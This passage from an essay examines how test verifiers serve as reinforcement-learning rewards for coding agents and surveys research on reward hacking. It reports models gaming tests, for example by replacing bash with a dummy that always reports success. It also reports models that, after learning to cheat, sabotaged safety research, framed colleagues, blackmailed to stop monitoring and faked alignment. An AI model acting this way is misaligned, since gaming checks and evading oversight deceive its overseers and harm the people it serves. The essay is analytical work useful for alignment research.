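| as a fail | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| leaves it out | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Counting "unknown" as a fail works best here because the policy already produces some work that the verifier can confirm. But the policy stops producing any of the undecided work, including the half that is correct. If the verifier can't confirm any solution to a task, every attempt fails and the policy learns nothing, as happens with a proof checker when the agent can't find proofs. Leaving undecided attempts out keeps the undecided work at 40% for good. It also favours obscure work over plainly wrong work, because only plainly wrong work loses reward.

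Designers can also drop whole tasks, as the Qwen Team does when the instructions are unclear. This avoids bad verdicts but changes what the policy practises. Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't reach a verdict on 51 of the 77 differing patches they inspected. If that share holds generally, about a fifth of all passing patches in their study couldn't be judged either way. A policy trained only on tasks with clear answers never sees a request that leaves out a detail, such as how to order tied invoices, so it gets no reward for asking about the detail or for reporting that a task can't be done.

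A designer could restore that practice by letting the agent report a faulty task, with evidence such as the name of a missing file. Somebody then has to judge the reports. Suppose an upheld report earns half as much as a solution, and reviewers uphold 20% of false reports. A false report then earns a tenth as much as a solution on average, so an agent with less than a 10% chance of passing honestly does better by filing one. Judging the reports is therefore an oracle problem too, although a missing file is much easier to check than a program.

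### A learner needs differences

A tester who replaces a weak oracle with a perfect one will catch more bugs, but a perfect oracle can still be a useless reward. In GRPO, a group teaches the policy nothing if all its attempts pass or all fail. For a policy that passes with probability *p*, the chance that this happens in a group of *G* attempts is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With 64 attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is about 0.1% when *p* is 10%, 53% when *p* is 1%, and 94% when *p* is 0.1%. It is also 53% when *p* is 99%, so even a perfect oracle provides no learning signal about half the time once the policy has nearly mastered a task.

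Graded rewards differ between attempts more often, and the simplest is the fraction of tests passed. But that fraction may not match how useful the program is. A backup program that copies every file but can't restore any of them is useless, yet it might pass half its tests. The median SWE-bench task has one test for the bug and 51 for everything else, so an agent that changes nothing gets 98% of the reward. An agent that fixes the bug but makes two of the other tests fail gets 96%. If seven attempts change nothing and the eighth makes this flawed fix, GRPO gives the fix an advantage of −2.6 and the others +0.4. The rewards differ by only two percentage points, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so when only one attempt differs from the rest, the advantages are the same however small the gap is.

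Small bonuses have the same effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom gave passing the tests a weight of 4 and putting the reasoning between the right tags a weight of 1. Suppose every attempt in a group fails the tests and half use the tags. Under GRPO's formula, the attempts with tags get +1 and the others get −1, the same as if half the group had solved the problem.

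Partial credit works better when the parts are useful on their own. In *NormWorlds-CF*, the model earned partial credit for correct statements about a system of rules, and far fewer groups had no differences in reward. For SWE-bench, a designer could require all the old tests to pass and give partial credit only for the new ones, but with only one new test, the reward would again be pass or fail.

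The best defence of the premise is that a developer can keep the oracle's strict verdict and change the tasks, choosing ones that the policy passes between 10% and 90% of the time. This seems right wherever enough such tasks exist, but someone has to keep replacing them as the policy improves. Tasks that are too hard can also encourage cheating if the tests have gaps. Golechha and colleagues wanted their models to cheat, and got more consistent cheating after switching to problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time.

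### The costs of error change places

In testing, a failure is the useful result because it leads someone to a bug. A check that catches one bug in ten is worth running as long as the failures it reports are real. In training, the policy learns to repeat whatever passes, including the 90% of wrong outputs that the same check would miss.

Testers also have good reason to avoid false alarms, which waste developers' time and eventually make them ignore the check. Suppose a project's tests pass 20% of wrong programs, and a new check would catch half of those but also fail 5% of correct programs.

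| | 1,000 changes by developers | 1,000 attempts by a policy |
|---|---|---|
| wrong programs | 10 | 900 |
| wrong programs that the old tests pass | 2 | 180 |
| wrong programs that only the new check catches | 1 | 90 |
| correct programs that the new check fails | about 50 | 5 |

The developers would investigate about 50 false alarms for each extra bug, and would probably switch the check off. In training, the check rejects 90 wrong attempts that would otherwise pass, along with five correct ones, which raises the correct share of passing attempts from 36% to 51%. Much of this contrast comes from how often the work is wrong in each setting, but it also matters that nobody has to investigate a false alarm in training. A test suite that developers have pruned for years to avoid false alarms may therefore be too lenient as a reward.

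False rejects are no longer a minor problem when they affect every honest solution. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that even careful designers can easily build a task that can be passed only by cheating. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, yet Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions. FrontierMath isn't meant for training, but a policy trained on it could get no reward for reasoning correctly on those problems.

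In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) created this situation on purpose by giving a model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so on nearly every attempt by the end. A reward can therefore be stricter than a developer's test suite, provided that someone has confirmed that honest solutions can pass.

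### Verdicts that nobody reads

When a test fails, a developer asks whether the code or the test is at fault, and sometimes fixes the test. Ordinary training has no such step. It makes a failed attempt less likely whether or not the test was fair, and an unfair test is still there the next time the task comes up.

Developers don't read most verdicts either, since a large project runs its tests many times a day and nobody studies the passes. An unread pass matters more in training, though, because it changes the policy, whereas a program stays the same when its tests pass. Developers also notice when results look strange. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, built tasks with such varied tests that they expected no single trick to beat them all. Their model replaced bash, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always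 reported success. A developer would suspect the tests if they all suddenly passed on unfinished code, but in training the model received the reward.

People can still read a selection of attempts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes choosing them by looking for unusually high scores and by having another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raise so many false alarms that METR reads the flagged runs before it counts any as cheating. Testers work the same way, and this manual review makes detectors useful even when they are far too noisy to apply penalties automatically.

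METR's comparison of the two methods also gives a rough idea, though from tiny numbers, of how many cases they miss. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the model found two more, and checking high scores found one more. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than they found together. If both tend to miss subtle cheating, which seems likely, the total is higher.

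Reading also takes expertise. METR found cheating easy to recognise when the model described its strategy, but otherwise a reader might have to know the task and study the code. A summary statistic can't replace this reading. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures cheating by the gap between the rewards from an insecure verifier and a secure one. EleutherAI points out that honest but buggy attempts also widen the gap when they pass the insecure tests. A developer would have to look at the attempts to tell whether the tests need improving or the policy has started to cheat.

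### What else a verdict teaches

A tester who wrongly passes a program misjudges only that program, but in training the same mistake can also change how the policy behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence. The researchers took coding tasks from the company's real training and told models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through made-up documents. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share the aims of their training, in situations unrelated to passing tests. Betley and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code.

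Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misbehaviour, and so did varied safety training. The most reliable remedy, according to Jose and Stastny, was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but did not misbehave more widely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a verdict concerns only the work it judges, because the verifier accepted the same kind of cheating with and without permission, yet the models learned different things from it. Presumably cheating with permission teaches a model to follow an instruction, while cheating without it teaches the model to ignore what people want.

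Later experiments only partly agree. Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their test scenarios, the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. The five runs without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on their combined misbehaviour score, while runs with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Once nearly every attempt cheated, the attempts within each group no longer differed, so training had almost no further effect and the misbehaviour stopped growing.

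They also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Its answers then described cheating favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no permission. The model's answers about cheating were therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from cheating.

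At AISI, Golechha and colleagues trained openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat consistently, but their wider misbehaviour varied. One model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, while average rates across all the tests were mostly well below 15%. Permission showed no clear benefit, and runs with permission had the highest rates in two of the tests. Golechha and colleagues later agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

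Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b without telling them about any cheats. Both models learned a wide range of cheats on their own but showed essentially no other misbehaviour. This was still true when the prompt warned GPT-OSS that cheating was terrible and it cheated anyway. Both models did become misaligned after supervised training of the kind that Betley and colleagues used. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents or hints may lead a model to see cheating as one kind of bad conduct, while a model that discovers cheats for itself learns a set of separate tricks, but they don't regard the question as settled. A reader commented that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had also failed and were never published. If so, the published results look more consistent than they should.

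So cheating can spread to much worse behaviour, but nobody has established when it does. There is stronger evidence that models which learn to cheat on some tasks also cheat on others. Yudelson and Ivanov saw this in new environments, though mostly on tasks that resembled the training tasks. Even this narrower effect means that a false accept can cause harm beyond the task where it happened.

Permission may also hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on bad examples paired with a permissive prompt. The models answered ordinary questions well but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the permissive one, even if it said the opposite. They had learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning. Training on a model's own outputs or including its reasoning, which is closer to RLVR, reduced the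 effect but didn't eliminate it. A developer who uses permission should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble those in training. Permission also doesn't fix the gap in the verifier, so the policy still doesn't learn to do the task.

### Is "hacking" the right word?

There is a good argument that the specification is to blame for reward hacking, although the term suggests that the agent is. Training selects for whatever behavior earns the most reward, so an agent that finds that behavior has done what it was trained to do. If the designers dislike the result, they specified the wrong reward. The agent also gets no sign of their disapproval, because every rewarded cheat makes cheating more likely. On this view, a hack is an ordinary false accept, and only a better specification can fix it.

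This describes older systems well. In a famous example, an AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. METR points out that this AI had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that it was doing anything unwanted.

Language models often can. After OpenAI's model o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling o3 beforehand not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, where it still planned to cheat in most runs. On some other tasks, o3 did think that its cheating was what the user wanted. An answer given afterwards is also weak evidence of what a model took into account when it acted. Remarks made along the way are better evidence. *Reward hacking is becoming more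 sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an attempt in which o3 labelled its own method a "cheating route" in the code, and Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. (o3 is an old model by now, and current models differ widely in how often they cheat.)

Much of the dispute comes from using "reward hacking" to mean two things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on the task it has been given. The boat is a clear case of the first. When o3 cheated in METR's evaluations, it was gaming the task, but its score there earned it no reward, so the behaviour must have come from earlier training. The specification argument explains how such a habit arises, but the habit can still be harmful in an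 agent that knows what its user wants and does something else.

The two views also lead to similar advice about training. METR suggests closing the gap in the scoring code that made the cheating possible, rather than penalising the cheating that a monitor detects. The Tencent team later closed such gaps with its online repairs.
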